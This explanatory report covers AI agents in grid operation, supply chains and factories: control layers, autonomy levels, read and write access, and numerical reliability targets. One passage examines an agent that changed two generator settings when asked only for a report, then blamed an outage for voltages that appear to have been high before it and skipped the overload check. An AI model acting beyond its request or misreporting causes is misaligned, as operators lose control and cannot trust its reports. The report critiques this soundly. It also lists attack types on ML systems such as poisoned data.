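# AI agents in supply chains and power grids: what reliable autonomous operation would require

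## How grids, supply chains and factories are run today, and what agents would change

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to pursue a goal over several steps. It calls other programs and may act on other systems. Companies, grid operators and laboratories propose using agents to help run electricity grids, supply chains and factories. The agents would help decide how much each power plant produces, when a warehouse reorders and which machine takes which job. Computers already make many of these decisions. Some come from a solver, a conventional program that computes an optimal or feasible plan from a mathematical model. Others come from fixed control loops, which respond to a measurement by a set rule. What agents could add depends on the work that solvers and control loops still leave to people.

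### Electricity grids

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. The grid's frequency shows whether they match. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, describes each interconnected grid as one large machine whose generators all turn together, normally at 60 hertz. The machine slows when demand exceeds supply and speeds up when supply exceeds demand, and the frequency falls or rises with it.

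Suppose a large power station fails. Energy stored in the spinning masses of the other generators flows into the grid at once, by physics alone. Governors, local devices that work much like a car's cruise control, sense the falling frequency and raise their generators' output within milliseconds to seconds. They stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. A central program called automatic generation control does that over the next minutes. It steers by a number called the area control error, which, leaving out small corrections, is

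$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S).$$

The first bracket is the actual minus the scheduled flow of power out of the operator's area, in megawatts. The second is the actual minus the scheduled frequency. *B* is a negative number that sets how much the area must help when frequency drifts. In NERC's example, an area with *B* = −50 MW per 0.1 hertz has bought 300 MW, but 310 MW is flowing in and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. Its error is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so it should generate 5 MW more. The software repeats this calculation at least every six seconds and signals the generators itself.

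| Layer | Time scale | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Relays that disconnect faulty equipment by a preset rule |
| Inertia and governors | Up to about a minute | Physics and local controllers |
| Automatic generation control | 1 to 10 minutes | A central program |
| Dispatch | Every 5 minutes | A solver, with an operator reviewing |
| Unit commitment | A day ahead, with later updates | A solver |
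| Outage planning | Weeks or more ahead | Engineers, using simulations |

The tasks in the top rows happen too fast for a person or for today's agents. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load dropped off the grid within seconds, which can be faster than operators can respond. The agent built in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) to schedule electric-car charging needed about 30 seconds per request, which is far too slow for a governor's job but tolerable for dispatch.

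Dispatch means deciding how much each power plant, battery or flexible load produces or consumes in the next interval. The tariff of the California grid operator, CAISO's *Section 34 Real Time Market* (2026), sets out how this works there. A solver starts about seven and a half minutes before each five-minute interval and looks several intervals ahead, but it produces binding instructions only for the next one. The problem it solves belongs to a family called optimal power flow. In its plainest form:

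$$\min_{p}\ \sum_g c_g(p_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_g p_g = D, \qquad |f_\ell(p)| \le F_\ell, \qquad p_g^{\min} \le p_g \le p_g^{\max}.$$

The problem is to choose the output *p* of every generator *g* so that total cost is as low as possible, while production equals demand *D*, the flow on every line ℓ stays within its limit *F*, and every generator stays within its own range. Fuller versions also include energy losses and voltages, which typically have to stay within 5% of their nominal value.

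Operators also require N-1 security, which means the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. In a made-up example, a city needs 100 MW. A distant plant can supply it at $20 per megawatt-hour over two parallel lines that carry up to 70 MW each, and a plant in the city charges $60. With both lines working, the distant plant could supply everything for $2,000 an hour, with 50 MW on each line. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 100 MW. N-1 security therefore limits the distant plant to 70 MW, and the city plant supplies the other 30, which raises the bill to $3,200 an hour. The extra $1,200 an hour has no visible benefit on nearly every day of the year, so a system rewarded only for low cost would have an incentive to avoid it.

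The solver also has to know what the grid is doing now. Meters report in turn, typically every two to six seconds according to NERC, so their readings are slightly out of step, and some are wrong or missing. A program called a state estimator looks for the set of voltages *x* that best fits all the readings together:

$$\min_x\ \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where *z* is what meter *i* reported, *h* is what it should have read if the voltages were *x*, and σ is the meter's usual error, so that good meters count for more. The result is the state estimate, the best calculated picture of voltages and flows in the grid. Dispatch inherits its mistakes. If the estimate shows a line in service that has in fact tripped, the solver can respect every limit in its model and still overload a real line.

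Large plants take hours to start, so operators choose a day ahead which ones will run, a step called unit commitment. *A WECC-based Model for Simulating Two-stage Market Clearing with High-temporal-resolution* (2023) simulates a year of this routine for the western United States, with 2,403 generating assets, hourly commitment and five-minute dispatch. Letting the dispatch solver look further ahead cut system costs by 0.12% at most. Even a small percentage matters when total costs are so large, and this is only one adjustment in one simulation, but the result suggests that big savings are more likely to come from outside the solver.

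People do the work outside the solver. A CAISO operator reviews each set of dispatch instructions before it goes out. After the loss of a plant or line, the operator can switch to a contingency mode that releases reserves. If the solver finds no feasible plan, operators fall back on manual dispatch. CAISO's operating procedure *Real-Time Market Activities* (2024) also tells staff to adjust the demand forecast that feeds the solver "if necessary". Deciding when it is necessary takes judgement, as does much of the operators' remaining work.

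### Supply chains and factories

A shop has to order its next batch before the shelf is empty, because goods take time to arrive. Planners call that delay the lead time. They forecast demand over the lead time and add a safety stock in case the forecast is too low. A common reorder rule places a new order when stock on hand and on order falls to

$$R = dL + z\sigma\sqrt{L},$$

where *d* is average daily demand, *L* the lead time in days, σ the day-to-day spread of demand, and *z* a factor that grows as the planner becomes less willing to run out. With 40 sales a day, a nine-day lead time, a spread of 10 and a 5% risk of running out (*z* = 1.65), the shop reorders at 360 + 50 = 410 units. The formula assumes a fixed lead time and days that do not influence one another. A port strike breaks the first assumption and panic buying breaks the second.

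Business software has applied such rules for decades. Under vendor-managed inventory, the supplier uses the retailer's stock data to decide how much the retailer orders, so handing this decision to an outside party is not new. But Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting agents, describes firms that still review their stock policies only periodically and for a limited set of critical parts, and logistics staff who collect carriers' bids, confirm availability and reconcile rates by hand.

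Ordering rules that are sensible for each company can produce a bad result for the whole supply chain. Say a retailer sells 10% more than usual for one week. It raises its forecast and its safety stock to match, and orders 20% more. The wholesaler sees only the order, treats it as demand and does the same. By the time orders reach the factory, a small rise in sales looks like a large rise in demand, and a slump follows while everyone works off the surplus. This growth in order swings from retailer to factory is called the bullwhip effect. In a similar story often told about Volvo, the sales department discounted green cars to clear a surplus, and the factory, unaware of the discount, saw green cars selling and built more.

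Inside the factory the central problem is scheduling. Each job needs certain machines in a certain order and has a due date, a machine handles one job at a time, and the process sets limits of its own, such as a furnace that must not cool between batches. A typical goal is to minimise the weighted sum of delays,

$$\sum_j w_j \max(0,\ C_j - d_j),$$

where job *j* finishes at *C*, was due at *d* and matters by weight *w*. Ten jobs on a single machine allow 3,628,800 sequences, and fifteen allow more than a trillion. Solvers cope by ruling out most of these without trying them. Below the schedule, simple industrial controllers hold temperatures, pressures and speeds. They belong to what engineers call operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

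People intervene when the solver's model no longer matches the shop floor, for example when a machine breaks or a customer phones to say that half the order will do for now. Someone has to decide which rule can be relaxed, and the information needed to decide is often in an email that no solver can read. A large part of the appeal of language models is that they can read it.

### Four things people call autonomous AI

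Energy systems have used AI for decades (Kroposki 2025, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*). The claim that "AI runs part of the grid" may therefore be true but not very informative, since at least four different kinds of software are called AI.

A forecasting model uses past data to predict quantities such as tomorrow's demand or next week's sales. A person or another system acts on the prediction, and the actual figure soon shows how accurate it was. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, includes forecasting among the main uses of machine learning.

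A solver turns a mathematical model into a plan and reports whether it found an optimum. Anyone can check the plan against the stated limits, but the solver can't account for anything left out of the model.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, which action to take in which situation. It can react very quickly, but its training gives no assurance that it will act well in situations unlike those it practised on. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) names HADREC, a system for real-time emergency control of grids, as one example of such a controller.

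An agent built on a language model works through text and tool calls. It can take a request in ordinary English, decide which programs to run, and change its plan when a result is unexpected. *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Xie, 2025), a talk to an ERCOT committee, defines an agent as software that perceives its environment, decides and acts on complex tasks "while continuously learning and improving itself". The requirement for continuous learning is too strict. The agents of Rojas and colleagues run on off-the-shelf models that nobody retrains between tasks, but they are still agents for the purpose of deciding whether to let them act.

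Mixing up the four leads to bad inferences. In July 2026 the trade magazine POWER reported a claim by Hendrik Hamann, chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security at Brookhaven National Laboratory, that studies for connecting data centres to the grid could take minutes instead of the current months or years, with speedups of up to a thousandfold. The systems he described learn from voltages, power flows and frequencies, and replace slow physical simulations. They are closer to forecasting models than to language-model agents. An agent could call one as a tool, but the thousandfold figure doesn't measure how well the agent would use it.

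### One task, step by step

Rojas and colleagues publish a record of an agent called GridDebugAgent working on a simulated network. A user asks it to disconnect the line between nodes 2 and 3 and report any voltage violations or overloads.

1. *Read the request.* The language model works out which line to open and which tools to call.
2. *Fetch the data.* It saves a snapshot of the network as it stands, then opens the line in the simulation.
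3. *Call the solver.* A power-flow program computes the new voltages, and a checking tool compares them with the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal. Node 5 stands at 1.070 and node 7 at 1.090, both too high.
4. *Interpret.* The model concludes that the generators' voltage settings should come down, and picks two generators and a new setting of 1.05.
5. *Act, then check.* It changes the settings in the simulation, runs the power flow and the voltage check again, finds no violations, and writes that the network is repaired.

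Every voltage in the final report comes from the simulator, but the agent's explanation of those voltages is less reliable. The agent writes that the outage caused the high voltages. However, another record in the same paper shows exactly the same values at nodes 5 and 7 of a standard 14-node test network with all its lines in service. If both records come from that network, as the matching figures suggest, the voltages were too high before the outage. The user also asked about overloads, but the record shows a voltage check in each round and no separate check of line loading.

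In step 5, the agent changed two generators, although the user had asked only for a report. This was not a malfunction, since its designers built it to make repairs, and it did no harm in a simulation. Rojas and colleagues separate read tools, which retrieve or compute information, from write tools, which change something, such as a schedule, a market bid or a control setting. With write access to a real grid, meaning permission to change data or send commands, the same agent would have changed two real generators without being asked. An agent that only proposes changes would have stopped after step 4 and left this one to a person.

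This was also one of the successes. The agent cleared every violation in 17 of 39 scenarios across three test networks. It succeeded in 61.5% of cases on the 14-node network and 23.1% on the 57-node one, where it often ran out of its allotted steps. Rojas and colleagues ran this test only with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may well do better, but real transmission grids have thousands of nodes.

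### What proponents expect to gain

The first argument for agents is speed, which would come from shortening the work around the solver. Rojas and colleagues argue that preparing data, setting up the model, repeating runs and writing reports take most of an expert's time on each scenario. That matches how engineers describe the work, but the paper presents it as a synthesis of workflow patterns, not a measurement. An agent does not compute faster than a solver. In the car-charging test, the agent took about 30 seconds to produce the same schedule that the solver it called produced alone in less than one.

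The more interesting promise is that agents could cover more cases than people can. Hamann says that uncertainty about demand, generation and weather can produce billions of plausible scenarios, and that operators analyse only a few. The Texas freeze of February 2021 shows how that can go wrong. By Kroposki's figures, demand reached 69 gigawatts, above both the typical winter peak of 57 and the extreme case of 67. Deloitte makes a similar argument for supply chains, where an agent could keep adjusting safety stocks for thousands of parts instead of a select few, but it describes this as potential and gives no measured result.

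The last argument is that grid operators face more data and more scenarios, often with less institutional experience to draw on than their predecessors had. It comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a page from OATI, which sells grid software, but sources with less commercial interest describe similar pressure. The American Public Power Association quotes John Moura of NERC saying that operators and generators must now do things "they were never originally designed to do at this scale and pace". Kroposki adds that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms.

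Xie expects agents to take over routine tasks while engineers stay in control, but he also lists as an open problem that agents tend to make mistakes when they carry out complex tasks from end to end. These two points are in tension, because someone qualified has to check the work of an agent that makes mistakes, and control rooms are short of qualified people. For example, if an agent screens ten thousand possible outages overnight, the morning shift still has to read the resulting list.

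## Choosing which decisions to hand over

If qualified people are scarce, the first question is which decisions an agent should make and which it should only prepare. "Outage planning" is too broad to treat as one decision. A planned outage starts when a maintenance crew asks to take a line out of service. Someone reads the request, compares it with other planned work, runs a power-flow study and approves it or proposes another date. On the day, an operator opens the switches. A mistake in the first step may waste a few minutes, but a switching mistake can kill a member of the crew. A useful list therefore has one line per step and notes what the agent would read, what it would change and how often the step runs.

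### Five questions for each step

Whether to hand over a decision depends partly on how much time there is to make it and act on it. That time runs from when the measurement is taken to when the action takes effect, so the agent's computation is only part of it. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on electricity transmission and distribution, gives the example of a battery that should respond within one second but whose data take five seconds to arrive. A faster model would not help in that case. If a person has to approve the action, the time they need to read and think counts too.

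*Can someone undo the action?* What matters is whether they can do so before it causes damage:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{undo}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

A wrong date in a planning database may be harmless for weeks, which leaves plenty of time to find it, but closing a breaker onto a line where people are working harms them immediately, and reopening it doesn't undo the harm.

*How large is the worst loss?* An average hides the rare case that matters most, and a single agent can repeat one error in many places. Suppose an agent misreads a holiday and orders 200 cartons too many for a shop, which loses $2 on each, or $400 in total. If the agent makes the same mistake for 1,000 shops, the loss is $400,000. Doing nothing can also cause serious harm. Stewart and colleagues point to Californian utilities that cut power in dry, windy weather because a damaged line could start a wildfire. They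 also mention a woman in Utah who climbed onto a live transformer. Cutting the power was the right decision, even though more than 800 homes lost electricity and the outage would count as a failure on a simple reliability score.

*Does a solver or a simple rule already do it well?* *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik* (Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI in grid control for the German engineering society VDE, calls for weighing every AI proposal against alternatives without AI. If the answer is yes, the discussion often ends there, which can save a lot of work.

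*Can anyone measure the outcome soon?* Operators can check today's forecast against tomorrow's demand. The measurement also has to capture what could go wrong, and the cost of a dispatch plan, for example, does not measure N-1 security.

Other lists overlap with this one. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, says an agent's risk depends partly on the scope of its actions, whether they can be reversed and how autonomous the agent is. Stiasny and colleagues plot uses of AI by the consequences of a wrong output and by how well someone can check it. They favour uses where the consequences are small or the check is good. For an agent that acts, a good check is enough only if it comes before the action or early enough to reverse it.

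It makes more sense to use the five questions in order than to add up points across them, because a total would let quick feedback offset a fatal accident. If a solver does the job well, or there is too little time, the agent should not make the decision. Otherwise, the worst loss and the chance of undoing it determine how much the agent may do alone. How well the results can be measured determines how soon there is enough evidence to let it do more.

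### Who starts the action, and who approves it

Once a step is on the list, its owner needs a way to record how much freedom the agent gets. VDE's *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*, published in July 2020, defines six levels of autonomy for grid operation, two of which are subdivided. The levels are adapted from those used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the software does | Examples VDE gives |
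|---|---|---|
| 0a | Shows the operator measurements | Voltage monitoring |
| 0b | Carries out the operator's remote commands | Remote-controlled equipment |
| 1a | Calculates in the background and informs | Forecasts, grid security calculations |
| 1b | Proposes actions for the operator to accept or reject | Congestion management |
| 2 | Acts without further approval once the operator starts it | Switching programmes |
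| 3 | Starts itself when a condition set by the operator occurs, then acts without approval | Protection, event-triggered switching |
| 4 | Runs normal operation and common faults, and calls the operator for rare disturbances | None in control-room practice |
| 5 | Needs people only to set goals and rules and to start it | None in control-room practice |

Levels 0 to 3 describe single functions, while levels 4 and 5 describe the whole system. VDE found nothing above level 3 in the control rooms of 2020 and did not expect levels 4 or 5 for whole grids within ten years. It expected level 4 for normal operation in parts of the local networks, and it wanted congestion management to move from level 1b to level 3. *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024), a conference talk, reported that a team was revising the scale.

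The scale makes it easy to see when software does something other than what the user asked for. For example, GridDebugAgent changed generator settings when the user wanted only a report, so it acted at level 2 on a request for level 1a.

The scale doesn't account for how predictable the software is. Protection relays have worked at level 3 for decades. A relay opens a breaker when a measurement crosses a set threshold, and an engineer can test it on either side of that threshold. An agent at level 3 would also start when a set condition is met, but it would then choose its own steps. The relay's long record therefore doesn't show whether an agent is safe at the same level.

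### Read access and write access

The word "agent" is even less informative than a level. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a September 2026 article from the German business publisher Haufe, argues that a system's access rights matter more than its label because they determine whether it can only read data or also change it.

Haufe describes a pilot at a distribution grid operator in which software built on a language model reads planning documents such as scanned site plans. One part requests missing documents by itself, and another copies details into the planning data, with staff checking the results. Haufe compares this with a control room agent built by the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, which only reads in its reported pilots. A company that allowed agents in planning but not in the control room would have approved the system that changes data and rejected the one that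 doesn't. Haufe concludes that companies should decide what to hand over for each step, not for whole departments.

This is a good starting point, provided that software outside the model enforces the access right. But write access is a very broad category, covering a note in a draft folder, an order to a supplier and a command to a circuit breaker. It should also include requests sent to outside companies, since the sender can't reliably take them back.

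Read-only access also carries risk. An agent that only reads data can still report the wrong location for a fault, and Stewart and colleagues note that such an error can mean digging up the wrong stretch of ground to reach a cable. A person can catch the error before it causes damage, but only if they have enough time and information to notice it.

Grid operators are currently cautious in roughly the way these distinctions suggest. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators preferred software that advises on critical decisions. These figures cover AI in general, so the share using language-model agents in daily operations is probably much lower.

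### Idaho National Laboratory's ranking by consequence

Stewart and colleagues sort uses of AI by how severe the consequences could be. Their white paper pairs eleven uses, from predictive maintenance to energy trading, with ten ways of attacking or corrupting a machine-learning system, and describes what could happen on the grid for each of the 110 combinations. The ten attacks come from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, and include false input data, poisoned training data and tampering with the model's output.

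It then judges the consequences by nine criteria:

- the size and length of an outage
- safety
- damage to operational technology
- privacy
- loss of critical data
- the cost of the event
- the reliability of the grid
- the utility's reputation
- people's ability to reason about the system

The result is a colour from green (lowest consequence) to red (highest). Four uses serve as examples.

| Use | Rank | One way it could go wrong |
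|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Green | False temperature readings lead staff to miss a repair |
| Model validation and shared data store | Yellow | Mislabelled data lead staff to accept a bad model |
| Fault location | Orange | Injected noise hides the true location and delays repair |
| Autonomous real-time grid control | Red | False frequency data split the grid or reconnect a line wrongly |

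Real-time control is at the top because a wrong output becomes a physical action before anyone can check it. Fault location is one step below, although it need not switch anything itself. Stewart and colleagues call it a "precursor to grid control", which is a good reason not to assume that read access is low risk.

The ranking estimates what happens if someone exploits a weakness, but not how often that would happen or how often the software would be wrong. The white paper gives no formula for turning nine criteria into one colour, so two utilities could fill in the same grid and get different results. It also warns that a "moderate" use in one company may be "high" in another. In the appendix, the entry for cybersecurity operations describes spoofed thermostat data, which looks like text from another row. The method is worth copying, but a utility should fill in its own grid rather than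 adopt the published colours.

In their white paper, Stewart and colleagues also rate the consequences of *not* using AI, with the same criteria. They judge the consequences to be high for fault detection, because without AI outages may grow and repairs may take longer. For autonomous grid control they judge them to be only moderate, although a compromised system would do the most harm there. These ratings are as rough as the others, but they suggest that a utility should use AI to help its staff find faults before it considers letting software control the grid.

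### Five decisions worked through

The table below applies the five questions to decisions from a grid, a shop and a factory. The answers are judgements about typical cases and could differ at a particular site.

| Decision | Time | Can someone undo it before harm? | Worst loss | Does a solver or rule do it well? | When is the outcome known? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise outage requests | Hours to days | Yes, by reading the original | A missed conflict between two outages | No | Same day, if someone compares | Hand over, read access only |
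| Five-minute dispatch | Minutes | Only partly | Overloads and a wide blackout | Yes | Cost soon, security rarely | Keep the solver |
| Substation switching | Seconds to hours | Often not | Death, ruined equipment, a wide outage | Partly | At once, together with the harm | Agent drafts, person approves |
| Reorder a fast-selling grocery item | Hours | Usually, until the goods ship | Spoiled stock or empty shelves | On ordinary days | Within days | Hand over, up to a fixed quantity |
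| Reschedule a furnace | Minutes to hours | Until the batch goes in | A ruined batch or a damaged furnace | Yes, if its inputs are right | Hours to days | Agent updates inputs, solver plans, person releases |

**Outage requests.** A language model is suited to summarising these requests because much of the material is free text. Stewart and colleagues describe how CAISO's staff sift through outage reports by hand, often under time pressure, and CAISO is piloting an assistant for this work. The dangerous error is an omission, because a summary that leaves out "the parallel line is also out until Friday" reads as smoothly as a complete one. The agent should therefore link every statement to the original request, and the engineer who approves the outage should still run the usual study. Under those two conditions, the agent can summarise every request without asking anyone first.

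**Five-minute dispatch.** A solver already handles this decision, so an agent that calls it only adds delay and a new source of error. The next interval's instruction can correct a bad one, but a line that trips before then can start a chain of failures that no later instruction can reverse. An agent may still be useful alongside the solver, for example by collecting the reasons for an unusual demand forecast so that the operator can decide whether to adjust it.

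**Substation switching.** Planned switching often leaves hours to prepare, and the result of each operation is visible immediately. Both facts favour delegation, but they aren't enough to justify it, because a mistake can do damage just as quickly. Proven automation already exists for much of the work. VDE's examples include fixed switching programmes that an operator starts. An agent could draft the sequence for an unusual job and compare it with the work permit. A qualified person should approve it, and crews should keep verifying by hand that equipment is dead before they touch it. Stewart and colleagues similarly conclude that software can text customers about outages by itself, but that a transmission breaker needs human supervision.

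**Groceries.** This is the best candidate of the five for write access. The shop can tell from sales within days whether the order was right, and can often change it before the lorry leaves. A maximum order size lets the company calculate the worst loss in advance. The reorder formula should keep handling ordinary days, since it costs little to run and gives the same answer every time. The agent is worth using when a supplier announces a delay or the shop plans a promotion. If it serves many shops, the company also needs a limit on the total order, for the reason given in the holiday example.

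A planner can discard a new furnace schedule until the batch is loaded, but few choices remain once the metal is hot. An agent could turn a customer's email into a new due date or quantity and have the solver compute a new sequence, which the planner then releases before loading. Temperature control stays with the existing controller, which is faster than the agent and has a far longer track record.

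None of the five cases leaves an agent in sole charge of a whole process. In the two where it can act without asking first, it either changes nothing or can spend only up to a fixed limit.

### Does success on easy tasks justify harder ones?

Most of these sources recommend starting small. Stiasny and colleagues advise grid operators to begin with low-risk or easily checked uses and to keep qualified staff as the final decision-makers. Haufe would add a new capability only after the previous one has been shown to work. Stewart and colleagues suggest running the software beside people first, then letting it act with their approval, and only then letting it act alone in specific functions.

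There is a good argument for this advice. Months of routine work show whether the data arrive on time, whether the agent stays within its permissions, and how often staff have to correct it. A vendor's brochure cannot provide this evidence. People also learn the agent's typical mistakes while those mistakes still do little harm.

The trouble is that routine work contains very few emergencies. Let *q* be the share of emergencies among all cases. The agent's overall success rate is then

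$$p = (1-q)\,p_{\text{routine}} + q\,p_{\text{emergency}}.$$

Suppose one case in 1,000 is an emergency, and an agent gets 99.9% of routine cases right and every emergency wrong. It is still right in 99.8% of all cases. Stewart and colleagues give 99% correct recommendations in a pilot as an example of a criterion for letting software act alone, and this agent would meet it.

Emergencies also differ from ordinary days in kind, not just in difficulty. A record built on normal winters would have contained nothing like the Texas freeze of 2021. Stewart and colleagues list "failure to generalize to novel fault conditions" among the risks of AI for fault location. They also warn that people may lose skills when software takes over their tasks. This is a problem for VDE's level 4, which leaves rare disturbances to operators who would by then have had less practice with ordinary ones.

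A good record in routine operation doesn't show that an agent is the right help in an emergency. Defenders of automation can reply that people are unreliable in emergencies too. VDE argues that human error becomes more likely as grids become more complex, and that automation can help keep supply secure. This is a fair argument for giving operators some form of help.

I think the advocates of small steps are right about nearly everything except emergencies, where I agree with the sceptics. A good record justifies handing over similar decisions that use the same data and tools under the same conditions. An agent that has ordered bread well for a year is a reasonable choice for ordering milk, but its record is little evidence of how well it would order during a port strike. The permission should therefore specify conditions as well as tasks. For instance, the agent may reorder while sales and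 delivery times stay within the range of the past two years, and a planner takes over when they don't. To extend the permission to emergencies, the company would need evidence from emergencies. Real ones are rare, so most of that evidence would have to come from simulations.

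## Setting a reliability target in numbers

How much evidence a company needs depends on how often it can accept a bad decision. An average success rate isn't enough to set that limit, because it counts all failures equally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Few people would choose the second. Average cost can also mislead, since a dispatch agent could lower it by ignoring N-1 security.

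A better target counts harmful decisions, meaning those that would breach a safety limit or cause a loss above a stated size if carried out. The company has to set that size before the trial starts, for example at $10,000 per order, because otherwise people will argue about each case afterwards.

### From an error rate to a number per year

Suppose an agent makes *N* decisions a year, a share *p* of them are harmful, and a check catches a share *c* of the harmful ones before they take effect. The number that get through each year is

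$$H = N\,p\,(1-c).$$

Dispatching a power grid every five minutes, for example, requires 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year. An agent that makes one harmful decision in 10,000 is right 99.99% of the time and makes about 10.5 harmful decisions a year. A check that catches 99% of them leaves 0.105 a year, or about one every 9.5 years.

That last figure is only right if the check's mistakes have nothing to do with the agent's. If both rely on the same wrong state estimate, for example, the check will approve the agent's error. Let *s* be the share of harmful decisions in which the check shares the error and therefore catches nothing. Then

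$$H = N\,p\,\big[\,s + (1-s)(1-c)\,\big].$$

| Check on the dispatch agent | Harmful decisions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 a year |
| Catches 99%, never shares the agent's error | One in 9.5 years |
| Catches 99%, but shares the error in half the cases | 5.3 a year |
| Catches 99.99%, but shares the error in half the cases | 5.3 a year |
| Catches 99%, but shares the error in a tenth of the cases | 1.1 a year |

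If the check shares half of the agent's errors, making it a hundred times more accurate barely improves reliability, but making it more independent of the agent improves it a lot.

The shares of a half and a tenth are assumptions, and a company would struggle to measure its own. Conventional software provides some evidence. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely than average to make another fail. A rare combination of outages could be such an input for a dispatch agent and its check. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review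 by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also concludes that a second version brings some gain, but notes disagreement in the field. Multiplying the two error rates, as the 9.5-year figure does, therefore needs its own justification.

### The size of the worst losses

The count *H* gives a slightly overloaded line the same weight as a regional blackout. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign but a few are catastrophic. The average loss is therefore a poor guide.

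Suppose agent A loses $100,000 every year through small mistakes. Agent B loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 million in the other. Both lose $100,000 a year on average, but B could bankrupt a small company.

One common measure of large losses is value at risk. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that the year's loss stays within with at least 95% probability. For A it is $100,000 and for B it is zero, so B looks safer, because its disaster lies beyond the cut-off. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by averaging the losses beyond the cut-off:

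$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \text{VaR}_u\,du.$$

CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of years if α is 95%, or in the worst 1% if α is 99%. In its worst five years out of a hundred, B loses $10 million once and nothing in the other four, so its 95% CVaR is $2 million. Its 99% CVaR is $10 million. A's CVaR is $100,000 at both levels. A company can compare these figures with what it could afford to lose.

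A fixed limit on total orders caps this figure for an agent that orders groceries, but calculating it for a grid requires estimating the probability of events that have hardly ever happened. *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (2024), from ESIG, a nonprofit association of electricity specialists, warns that data on extreme events are scarce and that CVaR may not be enough. It recommends adding stress tests of specific events, such as a winter cold snap with limited gas supplies. A target for an agent could likewise list scenarios that the agent must handle safely, however unlikely they are.

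Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their separate safety score has a milder version of the same problem. It multiplies the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of the violations, and a violation rated "high" counts only four times as much as one rated "low", although a blackout does far more than four times the harm of a late report.

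### One day in ten years

Grid planners across much of North America already aim for enough capacity that supply falls short, on average, on no more than one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. To estimate the average for a given system, called its loss-of-load expectation, they simulate many years with different combinations of demand and available generation, count the days with a shortfall in each year, and average the counts.

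*Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2022), written for a working group of the engineering association IEEE, explains that loss of load expectation (LOLE) is an expected count of days with a shortfall, though people often misread it as a duration. NERC (2021) compares it to a man's record of rainy days, in which he counts one day whether it rains for one hour or twelve. It is therefore a mistake to convert one day in ten years to 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. A grid that met the 24-hour version could fall short for one hour on each of 24 days in that decade.

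The count also leaves out how much power is missing. ESIG gives an example of a grid whose batteries can cover only part of an energy shortfall. Depending on when the batteries discharge, the remaining shortfall lasts four hours with a peak of 4 MW, or eight hours with a peak of 2 MW. Customers lose 14 MWh in both cases, and each case counts as one day if the shortfall falls within a single day. An agent with a target for hours of shortfall would choose the four-hour version, even if the shallower one were easier to manage.

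More basically, the calculation measures only whether the grid has enough supply, which limits its use for judging an agent. If a dispatch agent overloaded a line and blacked out a city on a day with plenty of spare capacity, the planners' figure would not change.

Stephen and colleagues call the one-day criterion arbitrary. Planners settled on it in the 1960s, and later users tended to take it as given. Texas has since added limits on the worst cases. The Texas Administrative Code requires that the expected number of shortfall events be at most one in ten years and that each event last less than 12 hours, with a 1% tolerance for exceeding that duration. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) explains that a shortfall must also not exceed the load that operators can safely rotate among customers, so that no group stays without power throughout. ERCOT (2026) proposed 13,988 MW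 as this limit for its 2026 simulation. An average combined with limits on duration and size is a better model for an agent's target than the one-day figure alone.

The dispatch agent with a fully independent check let through 0.105 harmful decisions a year. This does not show that it meets the planning standard of 0.1 days of lost load a year, because a harmful decision is not the same as a day of lost load. Planners have also already used that allowance for supply shortages, so the agent's failures would be additional. If each failure caused a day of lost load, such days would become about twice as frequent.

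A more sensible approach is to decide how much risk the agent may add and work backwards. Say the operator accepts 0.001 extra days of lost load a year, one hundredth of the planning standard, and estimates that one in ten of the harmful decisions that get through would cause such a day. With the independent 99% check, the agent's own error rate must satisfy

$$p \le \frac{0.001}{105{,}120 \times 0.01 \times 0.1} \approx \frac{1}{105{,}000}.$$

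If the check shares half of the agent's errors, the requirement becomes one in 5.3 million. So two operators with the same tolerance for blackouts could need agents that differ fiftyfold in reliability, depending only on how independent their checks are.

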